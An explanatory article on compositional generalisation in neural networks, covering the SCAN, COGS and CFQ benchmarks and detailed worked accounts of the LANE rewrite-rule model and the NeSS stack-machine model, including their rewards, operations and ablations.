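# Compositional generalisation in neural networks through learned symbolic rules and curriculum training

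## The problem, the benchmarks and the basic terms

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts correctly when each part appeared in training. A person who knows what "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice" without having heard it, because "twice" changes the meaning of every verb in the same way. A neural network trained on the same three expressions often fails to interpret "jump twice" correctly. Since about 2017, researchers have studied this problem mainly with small artificial languages, where they can control which combinations appear in training. Two recurring remedies in this work are to have the network learn explicit rules over a fixed set of symbols and to order the training examples from easy to hard.

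A method's symbol set is the collection of input and output tokens it works with, which its designers usually list before training starts. A primitive is a symbol that has a meaning by itself, such as "jump", which stands for the action JUMP wherever it occurs. A rule is a mapping with open slots that specifies how the meanings of parts combine. "Twice" belongs to a rule and is not a primitive, because it denotes nothing by itself. Its rule is x twice → X X, where x is a phrase and X is its translation, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP.

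Systematicity is generalisation to new combinations of known parts at familiar lengths, as when someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Productivity is generalisation to inputs or outputs longer or deeper than any in training. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) note in *Compositionality decomposed* that productivity is the more controversial claim about human language, because nobody can prove that a natural language contains infinitely many sentences. Testing a network for productivity is simple, since it only requires training on short sequences and testing on long ones.

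Interest in systematicity goes back to a 1988 article by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed, in the example that Kim and Linzen (2020) give in *COGS*, that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A person who stored the meaning of each whole sentence separately could know one and not the other. People do not have gaps like that, so they must build meanings from parts by some regular process. A symbolic system does so by construction. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, which learn associations, are not guaranteed to do so, because one can train a network that handles both sentences, but just as easily one that handles only the first. In their view, a network wired to guarantee systematicity would merely implement a symbolic system.

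That argument concerns explanation as well as performance, which is partly why it has persisted. In 2023 the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni offered a solution, a network trained on many small artificial grammars. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) objects, among other things, that the human participants in the same study did the task without comparable training.

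### SCAN

Lake and Baroni had earlier made the challenge measurable in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), which introduced SCAN, a task of translating commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. The input vocabulary has 13 words: the verbs "walk", "look", "run", "jump" and "turn", the directions "left" and "right", the modifiers "opposite" and "around", the repeaters "twice" and "thrice", and the connectives "and" and "after". The output vocabulary has six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN. "Turn" has no action of its own and always needs a direction, so "turn left" is a single unit meaning LTURN.

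Four of the grammar's five verbs can be used alone. All five can take a direction, left or right, either directly ("jump left") or with a modifier in between ("jump opposite left", "jump around left"). That makes 4 + 5 × 2 × 3 = 34 phrases. Each phrase can be used as it is or followed by "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102. A command is one of these 102, or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands in total. The grammar has no recursion, and no command is longer than nine words.

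A short list of rules translates all of them. In the list, u is one of the four verbs with an action of its own, while x and y are whole phrases:

- u left → LTURN U
- u opposite left → LTURN LTURN U
- u around left → LTURN U LTURN U LTURN U LTURN U
- x twice → X X, and x thrice → X X X
- x and y → X Y, but x after y → Y X

The rules for "right" mirror those for "left", and "turn" has its own simpler rules ("turn around left" is four LTURNs). "Jump around right" matches the pattern *u* around right, with "jump" as *u*. The primitive rule translates "jump" as JUMP, and substituting that into the pattern's rule gives eight actions: RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP. The agent turns a full circle to the right, jumping after each quarter turn. "Jump around right twice" repeats all eight actions, for a total of 16, because "twice" applies to the whole phrase before it, not just to "right".

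SCAN tests generalisation through the choice of split, the division of the commands into training and test examples. The Simple split randomly assigns 80% of the commands to training. Its test set includes "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", a new command whose two halves each occur in many training commands.

In the Jump split, the training set contains every command without "jump", plus "jump" as a one-word command. The network is then tested on "jump twice" and all the other composed commands with that verb. Lake and Baroni repeated the one-word command until it made up about 10% of training presentations, so too little exposure to the word could not explain a failure.

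*Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) added Around Right, in which all the words are common in training but one combination of them is new. The training set contains "walk right", "jump left" and "jump around left", but never "around right". The test set contains commands such as "walk around right", so the network has to generalise from the symmetry between "left" and "right" in other commands.

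The Length split puts all 16,990 commands of up to 22 actions in the training set and the remaining 3,920, which need 24 to 48 actions, in the test set. One test command, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", needs 25 actions. By the definitions above, this split tests productivity, but Liu, An and colleagues (2020) count it under systematicity in *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions*. They test productivity on an extended SCAN, with at most two "and"s in each training command and up to nine in each test command.

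All of these splits depend on someone's intuition about which combination is worth keeping back. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced the intuition with an optimisation. They recorded which grammar rules produced each example, and called the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. They then compared the training and test sets with a measure of overlap, the Chernoff coefficient. If item $i$ has frequency $a_i$ in training and $b_i$ in the test set, the coefficient is

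$$\sum_i a_i^{\alpha}\, b_i^{1-\alpha},$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. Divergence is one minus the coefficient, with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds. The small exponent means that presence in training counts for much more than frequency: a compound with training frequency 0.1 contributes a factor of 0.79, one with frequency 0.01 still contributes 0.63, and an absent one contributes nothing.

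A greedy algorithm assigns examples to the two sets, maximising compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The resulting splits are called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. SCAN has three, each with a compound divergence of about 0.73, compared with 0.05 for a random split. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (Jiang and Bansal, 2021) gives an example from MCD1. The training set includes "jump around left thrice" and "jump opposite left twice", but no verb appears with "around left twice" until the test set, which includes "jump around left twice".

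### The early scores

Lake and Baroni tested 180 variants of a recurrent sequence-to-sequence network. An encoder reads the command word by word into a vector, and a decoder writes out the actions one at a time. Their best variant overall was a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information. The table compares its scores with those of the Transformer, the attention-based architecture behind today's language models. Most of the Transformer figures come from *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020). The Simple figure comes from a random split by Keysers and colleagues with a smaller training set.

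| Split | A test command | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Jump | jump twice | 0.08% (best variant 1.2%) | 1.0% |
| Around Right | walk around right | 2.5% | 53.3% |
| Length | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| MCD, mean of three | jump around left twice | 6.1% (with attention) | 0.9% |

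On the individual MCD splits the Transformer scored 0.4%, 1.6% and 0.8%, in the figures that Liu and colleagues list.

The near-perfect score on Simple reflected real generalisation, since the LSTM still reached about 93% when it trained on only 4% of the commands. But the networks needed training examples that closely resembled the test. When Lake and Baroni reran the Jump experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command, the same network scored 90%, because LTURN also appears in the output of many other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurs only with the lone "jump". The network's internal vectors fit this account. "Run" lay close to "look", with a cosine similarity of 0.73, but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at just 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about them did not carry over. A learner that had the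 rule would have needed no composed "jump" commands in training, but the best Jump network scored 38.3% with 8 of them and 88.4% with 32.

Around Right tests whether a network can recombine thoroughly familiar words, whereas Jump is arguably a test of learning a new word from a single context. When Loula and colleagues withheld only "jump around right" and left "around right" in training with the other verbs, the LSTM scored 98.4%. When they withheld "around right" for all verbs, it scored 2.5%. Training on the phrase with just one verb was enough for almost perfect transfer to "jump". The network could extend a phrase to another verb by analogy but could not assemble it from "around" and "right". In *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), Baroni describes this as generalising in a "fuzzy, similarity-based way".

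Stopping too early explains only some of the decoder's errors on the Length split. When Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the right number of actions, accuracy rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%.

The MCD splits expose a further weakness. Jiang and Bansal examined a Transformer that keeps separate vectors for a word's meaning and its grammatical function, which makes it easy to swap one verb for another (a property close to what mathematicians call equivariance). It scored 95.8% on Jump, where it had to put a new verb into familiar phrases, but 7.7% on MCD1, where it could not apply "twice" to a phrase that had never preceded that word in training. Given "jump around left twice", it often produced the memorised output for "jump around left thrice" or "jump opposite left twice", and sometimes something in between, with 11 repetitions instead of the correct 8.

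These scores are out of date. By 2020, a pretrained Transformer had nearly solved Jump, though not Length or MCD. The splits are still in use, and *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) targets Jump and Around Right.

### Other benchmarks

SCAN is tiny and perfectly regular, so success on it could reflect a method's fit to one toy grammar. Several other datasets differ from it in size, task or closeness to natural language.

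MiniSCAN, from *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019), is a version of SCAN small enough for people to learn in a laboratory. Four of its seven invented words name coloured circles, and the other three are functions. For example, if "dax" is RED, then "dax fep" is RED RED RED. The learner gets 14 training examples and must then interpret new combinations of the words. Liu and colleagues report that people averaged 84.3% and a standard recurrent network 2.5%.

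PCFG SET, by Hupkes and colleagues, consists of nested string operations. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J. Its systematicity test uses particular pairs of words that appear in training only separately, and its productivity test uses sequences longer than those in training.

COGS pairs English sentences with logical formulas. Its training set deliberately omits some patterns that appear in the test. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, some verbs appear only in the active voice, and clauses nest at most two deep. Some test sentences use "hedgehog" as an object, put those verbs in the passive, or nest clauses three to twelve deep. Kim and Linzen found that Transformers and LSTMs scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on those with the omitted patterns.

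Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), by Keysers and colleagues, contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The task is to turn each question into a database query. The data is generated from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits hold out combinations of these rules. Recurrent networks and Transformers scored above 97% on a random split and below 20% on the MCD splits. Across splits, compound divergence predicted their accuracy far better than differences in length did (R² of 0.81 to 0.88, against 0.11 to 0.22).

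In the HINT benchmark, the input is a series of images of handwritten digits and operators, and the output is the value of the expression, so a system has to learn both to read the symbols and to combine them. Its test set includes expressions that are longer or involve larger numbers than those in training.

### Curricula

A curriculum is a schedule that presents training examples in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard, and each stage is called a lesson. The idea entered neural network research largely through the psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman, who reported in 1993 that a small recurrent network failed to learn a grammar with embedded clauses when trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when training began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. Yoshua Bengio and three co-authors named the method curriculum learning in 2009 and tested it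 on shape recognition and language modelling.

Symbolic rules and curriculum training can each be used without the other, but systems often combine them. The model of Liu and colleagues learns to pick out phrases and rewrite them with rules such as x twice → X X. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that learns to operate a symbolic machine, which assembles the output from pieces. Both models reached 100% on SCAN's Jump, Around Right and Length splits, and both trained on short examples before long ones. Starting with short examples helps because the training data give only the command and the final actions. The system has to discover the steps in between by trial and error, and on a long command almost every trial fails. When Liu and colleagues dropped the curriculum, their model scored 0% on every SCAN split,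 including the random one. A perfect score from such a system is therefore evidence about its rules and training order together, and crediting either one requires testing the system without the other.

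## Learning rewrite rules with variables

Liu and colleagues named their model LANE, short for Learning Analytical Expressions. They use "analytical expression" to mean a string that can contain variables as well as words, such as "x after y twice". LANE shortens a command step by step. At each step it picks a phrase, translates it into actions, stores them and replaces the phrase with a variable. The idea comes from an argument in cognitive science that language works through functions with open slots. In one of Baroni's examples, a speaker who knows "super-good" can also form "super-bad", because the prefix "super-" does the same thing to whatever adjective fills the slot.

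The model consists of two neural networks, the Composer and the Solver, and a store called the Memory. The Composer picks out a phrase, and the Solver translates it into a template of actions, variables or both. For example, the template for "x twice" is X X. The Memory holds finished pieces of output in slots, one for each variable. The model is trained on the ordinary SCAN pairs of a command and its actions, with no indication of which phrases to pick or which templates to use.

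### One command from start to finish

LANE translates "run opposite left after walk twice" in six steps. All memory slots are empty at the start.

| Step | Phrase | Template | Slot x afterwards | Slot y afterwards | Command afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run | RUN | RUN | empty | x opposite left after walk twice |
| 2 | left | LTURN | RUN | LTURN | x opposite y after walk twice |
| 3 | x opposite y | Y Y X | LTURN LTURN RUN | empty | x after walk twice |
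| 4 | walk | WALK | LTURN LTURN RUN | WALK | x after y twice |
| 5 | y twice | Y Y | LTURN LTURN RUN | WALK WALK | x after y |
| 6 | x after y | Y X | WALK WALK LTURN LTURN RUN | empty | x |

At step 5, the Composer passes "y twice" to the Solver, which produces the template Y Y. The model replaces each Y with the content of slot y, which is WALK, and empties the slot. It then writes WALK WALK into an empty slot, which is y again. At step 6, the Composer picks the whole remaining expression, so the result is the final output.

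The order of the steps affects the output. At step 5 the expression is "x after y twice". If the Composer had picked "x after y" first, "twice" would have applied to the entire command, and the output would have been WALK LTURN LTURN RUN WALK LTURN LTURN RUN. Picking "x after y" becomes the right choice at step 6, so the Composer has to take the surrounding words into account. Liu and colleagues show two of the structures it learned. It attaches "twice" to "look" alone in "walk and look twice", and to "look opposite left" in "look opposite left twice after turn around right".

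The rules in the table are slightly more general than SCAN's. SCAN's grammar has separate rules for "opposite left" and "opposite right", and doesn't translate "left" by itself. Here "left" is a primitive that means LTURN, and the single rule x opposite y → Y Y X covers both directions.

### The Composer and the Solver

The Composer builds phrases by merging neighbouring items. Each word or variable starts as a vector. A Tree-LSTM, a version of the LSTM that works on trees, then computes a vector for every pair of neighbours. Like an ordinary LSTM, it keeps two vectors for each item, a cell state $c$ that carries information forward and a hidden state $h$. For a left item $L$ and a right item $R$, the merged item has

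$$c = f_L \odot c_L + f_R \odot c_R + e \odot g, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c),$$

where $g$ is new content that the network computes from $h_L$ and $h_R$, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The gates $f_L$, $f_R$, $e$ and $o$ have entries between 0 and 1 and control how much passes through. Because each child has its own gate, the network can keep information from one and discard it from the other.

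The Composer then scores each candidate pair by taking the inner product of its vector $r_k$ with a learned vector $q$. The scores become probabilities in the usual way:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\langle q, r_k\rangle}{\sum_j \exp\langle q, r_j\rangle}.$$

For "x after y twice", the candidates are "x after", "after y" and "y twice". In Liu and colleagues' example, their scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so the Composer merges "y twice".

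The Composer then checks whether the merged item is a recognisable expression, meaning one that is ready for translation. It computes $p_c = \sigma(W_c r + b_c)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $p_c$ exceeds 0.5, the phrase goes to the Solver. If not, the Composer keeps the merged item and merges again. A three-item phrase such as "x opposite y" takes two merges, so the check has to reject the result of the first.

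The Solver is an LSTM encoder and decoder with attention, much like the networks that had failed on SCAN. In LANE, however, it usually processes only a few items at a time. Liu and colleagues explain in their appendix that, at each position in the template, the Solver can choose any action word but only variables whose slots are full.

### Training by trial and error

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. This does not work here because the Composer has to pick one phrase from a set of distinct options. A small change in its weights usually leaves the choice the same and occasionally switches it to a different phrase, so the error has no useful gradient. The two networks cannot be trained separately either, because the data contain no correct phrases for the Composer and no correct templates for the Solver.

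Liu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Their version is hierarchical: the Composer sets a subgoal by choosing a phrase, and the Solver acts on it. The sequence of symbolic operations that turns an input into an output is called an execution trace. Let $s^t$ be the current expression and memory at step $t$, $G^t$ the phrase that the Composer picks and $a^t$ the actions that the Solver produces. The Composer's policy $\pi_\theta(G^t \mid s^t)$ gives the probability of each phrase, and the Solver's policy $\pi_\varphi(a^t \mid G^t, s^t)$ gives the probability of each translation. Training maximises the expected reward $R(\tau)$ of an execution trace $\tau$, and the gradient is

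$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(G^t \mid s^t) + \nabla_\varphi \log \pi_\varphi(a^t \mid G^t, s^t)\Big)\right].$$

The sum arises because the probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its choices, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The current state and the two choices determine the next state, so the transitions between states add nothing to the gradient. Backpropagation can compute the gradients of the log-probabilities, and the formula requires no gradient through the choices themselves.

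Averaging over every possible trace would take far too long, so the model samples ten traces for each example. It subtracts the mean reward of the ten from each trace's reward, which makes the estimate less noisy. Training then makes a trace more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below.

The Composer has a learning rate of 0.1 and the Solver a rate of 1.0. Liu and colleagues reason that the choices of the Composer, the higher-level network, should not change quickly, because the Solver has to learn to translate whatever phrases it receives, which is difficult if those phrases keep changing. They compared four pairs of rates and concluded that a slower Composer was essential. In the paper's published peer reviews, one reviewer quotes an earlier draft as claiming that the model did not depend much on the learning rates, and objects that the paper's own plot shows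 otherwise.

### The two rewards

The first reward measures how similar the model's output $a$ is to the correct output $o$:

$$R_s = \frac{|a \cap o|}{|a| + |o| - |a \cap o|}.$$

Here $|a|$ is the length of $a$, and $a \cap o$ is the longest unbroken run of actions that the two sequences share. An output that is partly right earns partial credit, whereas a reward for exact matches alone would give it zero. The incorrect order for "run opposite left after walk twice" produces eight actions, while the correct sequence has five. Their longest shared run, WALK LTURN LTURN RUN, has four actions, so the reward is 4 / (8 + 5 − 4) = 0.44.

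Similarity cannot distinguish a reusable rule from a memorised answer. The model can translate "jump twice" in one step as JUMP JUMP, which is a degenerate trace: it emits the whole output at once and so memorises the example. It can also translate "jump" as JUMP and then apply x twice → X X. Both outputs are correct, but only the second trace contains a rule that applies to "walk twice". The second reward therefore measures simplicity:

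$$R_a = \frac{T^*}{T}, \qquad R = R_s + \gamma R_a,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in the trace, $T^*$ is the number of steps whose template contains only variables, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The following table works out the total for two ways of translating each of two commands.

| Command | Steps in the trace | R_s | R_a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jump twice | jump twice → JUMP JUMP | 1 | 0/1 | 1.0 |
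| jump twice | jump → JUMP; x twice → X X | 1 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| jump around left | jump → JUMP; x around left → LTURN X LTURN X LTURN X LTURN X | 1 | 0/2 | 1.0 |
| jump around left | jump → JUMP; left → LTURN; x around y → Y X Y X Y X Y X | 1 | 1/3 | 1.17 |

Subtracting the mean makes this small bonus effective. If nine of the ten sampled traces for "jump twice" memorise the answer and one uses the rule, the mean reward is 1.025. After subtraction, each memorising trace has a reward of −0.025 and the trace with the rule has +0.225. Training then makes memorisation less likely even though it gave the right answer. Without the simplicity reward, all ten traces would earn 1.0 and the example would favour neither memorisation nor the rule.

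Liu and colleagues describe the aim as having the fewest kinds of templates overall. The formula only approximates this, since it measures the share of steps in a single trace that contain only variables. It does not account for whether the same template appears in other traces.

### Results on SCAN and MiniSCAN

LANE scored 100% on Simple, Jump, Around Right, Length and all three maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, averaged over five runs. Liu and colleagues' strongest comparison model without extra resources was CGPS, a network that represents primitives and functions separately. It scored 98.8% on Jump, which tests a new verb, 83.2% on Around Right and 20.3% on Length, but below 2% on each of the MCD splits, which test new combinations of rules.

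It also scored 100% on MiniSCAN's Limit task, ahead of the human average and CGPS, which scored 76.0%. The task has only eight test examples, so this is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the model generalises better than people, because the task is relatively simple.

The productivity test, SCAN-ext, has 20,506 training commands with at most two "and"s and 4,000 test commands with up to nine. LANE's accuracy stayed perfect as the commands grew longer. The accuracy of CGPS and the standard recurrent network mostly followed how common each length was in training. LANE has an advantage because its Solver can translate a long command in steps. After "jump and walk" has become x, the next "and" again gives "x and y", so the same rule applies. Each step also empties the slots it uses, so a longer chain need not use more memory.

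SCAN-ext is still an easy test of structure. In a chain such as "jump and walk and run", the output is the same whichever "and" the model handles first. The longer commands mostly require the model to apply one rule more often, and they barely test how it handles deeply nested phrases.

### Removing parts of the model

Two of the ablations, experiments that remove part of a system, help to explain these scores. (A third removed the easy-to-hard training order.)

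| Split | Full model | Without the Composer's check | Without the simplicity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Jump | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Around Right | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Length | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| MCD1 | 100% | 5.3% | 100% |
| MCD2 | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |
| MCD3 | 100% | 2.6% | 78.8% |

Liu and colleagues label the first variant "without Composer", but it keeps the half of the Composer that builds trees and drops only the check. The model therefore never sends a phrase to the Solver early or replaces it with a variable. It builds a tree over the whole command, turns it into a vector and decodes the output from that. It does about as badly as the ordinary recurrent networks on every split except Simple, so tree structure alone is not enough for SCAN, and the model also has to replace finished phrases with variables.

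The simplicity reward matters on only two splits, because the model found general enough rules without it on the other five. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to templates that were not general enough. The calculation for "jump around left" suggests how this could happen on Around Right, where "around right" never occurs in training. A template with LTURN written into it fits every training command as well as x around y → Y X Y X Y X Y X does, so a reward based on similarity alone scores the two equally, even though the LTURN template fails on "walk around right".

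The reward can also make training less reliable. In *Compositionality Generalization*, the notes that accompany their code, Liu, An and colleagues warn that training sometimes fails to converge, and that convergence is harder when γ is 0.5 or 1.0. They recommend trying again with another random seed, and say accuracy reaches 100% "if the training succeeds". Their code sets γ to 0 by default, and they recommend 0.5 only for Around Right and MCD3, but in the paper they report using the same settings, including γ = 0.5, for every experiment. Failed runs can be recognised by their low accuracy on the training data, so choosing among runs need not involve the test set. But a single training run of LANE, which takes 20 to 25 hours on one graphics processor, may not produce a perfect score.

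### What the design already contains

Liu and colleagues call LANE the first neural model to pass all these tests without extra resources, which they define as "data or data specific rules other than original training data". The claim holds by that definition, because LANE trains on no artificial examples and receives no grammar or list of verbs. An earlier program synthesis system also scored 100% on Simple, Jump, Around Right and Length, but its designers sampled its training languages from a meta-grammar, a hand-written distribution over grammars.

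The definition leaves out the architecture, and several reviewers of Liu and colleagues' paper objected to this. One argued that the Memory and the training order could count as additional resources. Another considered the label inappropriate because the components, the reward and the training order all steer the model towards certain solutions. A third, who strongly favoured publication, pointed out that the designers built the notions of rule and variable into the model, which then learns only the particular rules.

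Variable slots provide much of the generalisation that the Jump split tests. When the Solver translates "y twice", its input is the vector for y, which is the same whether the slot holds WALK or JUMP, so the template cannot depend on the verb. Once the model has learned "jump" → JUMP from the one-word command and "y twice" → Y Y from other verbs, it will translate "jump twice" correctly as long as the Composer picks "jump" first. An ordinary network has to learn from examples that "twice" works the same way for every verb, whereas this follows from LANE's design. LANE still has to learn during training that "jump" should become a variable and "twice" should not.

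The tree structure adds further assumptions. A phrase must be an unbroken stretch of the command, and its translation must not depend on the words around it, because the Solver receives only the phrase and the Memory. Later steps can move or repeat that translation but cannot alter it. SCAN satisfies these conditions. For example, "walk twice" means WALK WALK in every command where it forms a phrase, and those two actions stay together in the output.

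The model still has to learn from pairs of commands and actions what "thrice" means, that "after" reverses the order, and how much of a command "twice" applies to. Learning this is a substantial achievement. But LANE's success is weak evidence that a neural network will develop variables by itself, since LANE's designers supplied them. Microsoft Research's *NeurIPS 2020* (2021), an article about the model for a wider audience, similarly describes the process of abstraction as an inductive bias, a built-in preference for certain solutions, while stressing that the rules are not predefined.

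LANE's variable slots fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's description of such designs as mere implementation of a symbolic system, but the networks that decide when to use the slots do not. Without the simplicity reward, the model scored 0% on Around Right even though it had the same slots.

Researchers have been cautious about how widely LANE's design applies. *Compositional Program Generation for Few-Shot Systematic Generalization* (Klinger, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists LANE as a "dataset-specific model". *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2021), which several of LANE's designers co-wrote, calls it highly specific to SCAN. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) adds the practical objection that symbolic systems of this kind need complicated training and a search through a large space of possible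 grammars.

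## Learning to operate a stack machine

LANE can change a command only by picking a phrase and filling in a template. Chen and colleagues gave their model, the Neural-Symbolic Stack Machine (NeSS), a more general set of operations. NeSS pairs a neural network, called the controller, with a small symbolic machine that reads words one at a time and copies, reorders and joins pieces of output. The controller chooses each operation, and the machine carries it out exactly. The same design also parses program code, so it is not specific to SCAN. It extends an earlier parsing machine that Xinyun Chen, Chang Liu and Dawn Song described in *Towards Synthesizing Complex Programs from Input-Output Examples* (2017), adding a memory and operations for assembling sequences of any kind.

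### The seven operations

The machine has a queue of unread words, a stack and a memory. The stack is a pile of lists called frames, and each frame can hold both words and finished pieces of output. The memory holds one piece of output at a time.

| Operation | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| SHIFT | moves the next word from the queue to the end of the top frame |
| REDUCE | replaces the contents of the top frame with actions that the controller supplies |
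| PUSH | puts a new, empty frame on top of the stack |
| POP | removes the top frame and adds its contents to the end of the frame below |
| CONCAT_M | joins chosen pieces of output and puts the result in the memory |
| CONCAT_S | joins chosen pieces of output and puts the result in the top frame |
| FINAL | stops and returns the top frame as the output |

For the two CONCAT operations, the machine lists the items in the top frame, followed by the content of the memory, and numbers them from 0. The controller then gives the positions of the items to join, and can repeat an item by giving its position several times.

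The following trace translates "jump around right" and uses every operation at least once.

| Step | Operation | Frame below | Top frame | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHIFT | – | jump | – |
| 2 | REDUCE (JUMP) | – | JUMP | – |
| 3 | SHIFT | – | JUMP, around | – |
| 4 | PUSH | JUMP, around | empty | – |
| 5 | SHIFT | JUMP, around | right | – |
| 6 | REDUCE (RTURN) | JUMP, around | RTURN | – |
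| 7 | POP | – | JUMP, around, RTURN | – |
| 8 | CONCAT_M (2, 0) | – | around | RTURN JUMP |
| 9 | CONCAT_S (1, 1, 1, 1) | – | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP | – |
| 10 | FINAL | – | the same eight actions, returned as output | – |

The PUSH at step 4 is necessary because REDUCE replaces everything in the top frame, so translating "right" without a new frame would erase JUMP and "around". At step 8, JUMP is item 0, "around" is item 1 and RTURN is item 2, so positions 2 and 0 give RTURN JUMP. At step 9, "around" is item 0 and the piece in the memory is item 1, and the controller specifies four copies of that piece.

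### What the controller sees

At each step the controller receives the next word in the queue, the top two frames and the memory. It does not see deeper frames. Four LSTMs turn these inputs into the vectors $e_{tok}$ for the next word, $e_{cur}$ for the top frame, $e_{pre}$ for the frame below it and $e_M$ for the memory. A further network $f$ then gives each of the seven operations a probability:

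$$p(\text{operation}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(e_{tok}, e_{cur}, e_{pre}, e_M)\big).$$

Three operations also need arguments, and a separate network supplies them for each. The network for REDUCE is an ordinary LSTM encoder-decoder with attention. It receives only the top frame, so "jump" and "around" cannot influence its translation of "right" at step 6. The networks for CONCAT_M and CONCAT_S are pointer networks, which choose positions in a list instead of symbols from a vocabulary, so they can copy and reorder pieces of output but cannot produce a new action.

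The controller needs the second frame to decide how words group together. Chen and colleagues explain this with arithmetic. Suppose the top frame contains y and the next symbol is a multiplication sign. If the frame below contains a plus sign, the machine should keep reading, because multiplication takes precedence over addition. If the frame below contains another multiplication sign, the machine should POP first and complete the earlier product. SCAN requires a similar choice. In "walk and jump twice", the controller should read "twice" while JUMP is alone in the top frame, because only the jump is repeated. In "jump around right twice", it should finish "jump around right" before it reads "twice".

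*Towards Synthesizing Complex Programs from Input-Output Examples* explains that seeing only a bounded part of the stack helps the controller handle long inputs, because it then has only a small, finite number of cases to learn. A longer input takes more steps, but each step presents a case that short inputs have already covered. In contrast, an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network works from a representation of the whole command, and a command longer than any in training can produce a representation unlike any the network has learned to decode.

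The LSTM that computes $e_{tok}$ reads the queue in both directions, so words further ahead can affect the vector for the next word. But to choose an operation, the controller first assigns the next word to a category and uses a vector for that category instead, which can carry much less information about later words.

### Degenerate traces

Like LANE, NeSS can memorise an example with a degenerate trace, which repeats SHIFT to the end of the command and then writes the entire output with a single REDUCE. For "jump twice", the trace is SHIFT, SHIFT, REDUCE (JUMP JUMP), FINAL.

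This option exists for every training example, because the network behind REDUCE is a complete sequence-to-sequence model and can output a sequence of any length. Chen and colleagues count this as a strength because NeSS can then represent anything an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network can. One of their reviewers pointed out that NeSS could also benefit from future improvements in such networks. But a controller that relies on degenerate traces is itself an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network, so there is no reason to expect it to handle new combinations better than other such networks do.

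The training data cannot rule these traces out, because they give the correct output by construction. LANE handles the same problem with a reward for simplicity. NeSS finds its training traces by search, working from short examples to long ones, and accepts a degenerate trace only if it finds no other within a fixed budget. In the SCAN search, REDUCE can write at most two actions. This limit still allows REDUCE (JUMP JUMP) for "jump twice", so the preference for non-degenerate traces is also necessary. For "jump" alone, the degenerate trace is correct because there is nothing to combine.

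### Operational equivalence

Different commands often need the same operations with different arguments:

| Command | Trace |
|---|---|
| walk twice | SHIFT, REDUCE (WALK), SHIFT, CONCAT_S (0, 0), FINAL |
| jump twice | SHIFT, REDUCE (JUMP), SHIFT, CONCAT_S (0, 0), FINAL |
| walk thrice | SHIFT, REDUCE (WALK), SHIFT, CONCAT_S (0, 0, 0), FINAL |

Chen and colleagues build their definition on this observation. Let $S$ be the set of valid machine states, $\mathrm{Op}(s)$ the operation that the translation requires in state $s$, and $R(s, a, b)$ the state that results from replacing $a$ with $b$ throughout $s$. Then $a$ and $b$ are operationally equivalent if and only if

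$$R(s,a,b) \in S \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Op}(R(s,a,b)) = \mathrm{Op}(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

Replacing one with the other always leaves a valid state and never changes which operation comes next, though it may change the operation's arguments.

NeSS cannot check every state during training, so it uses a test that needs less computation. When two examples in a training batch have the same sequence of operations, NeSS matches their words by position and learns to put each matched pair in the same category. For example, "walk twice" and "walk thrice" have the same sequence, so "twice" and "thrice" go in the same category. NeSS treats outputs the same way, so WALK WALK and WALK WALK WALK also share a category.

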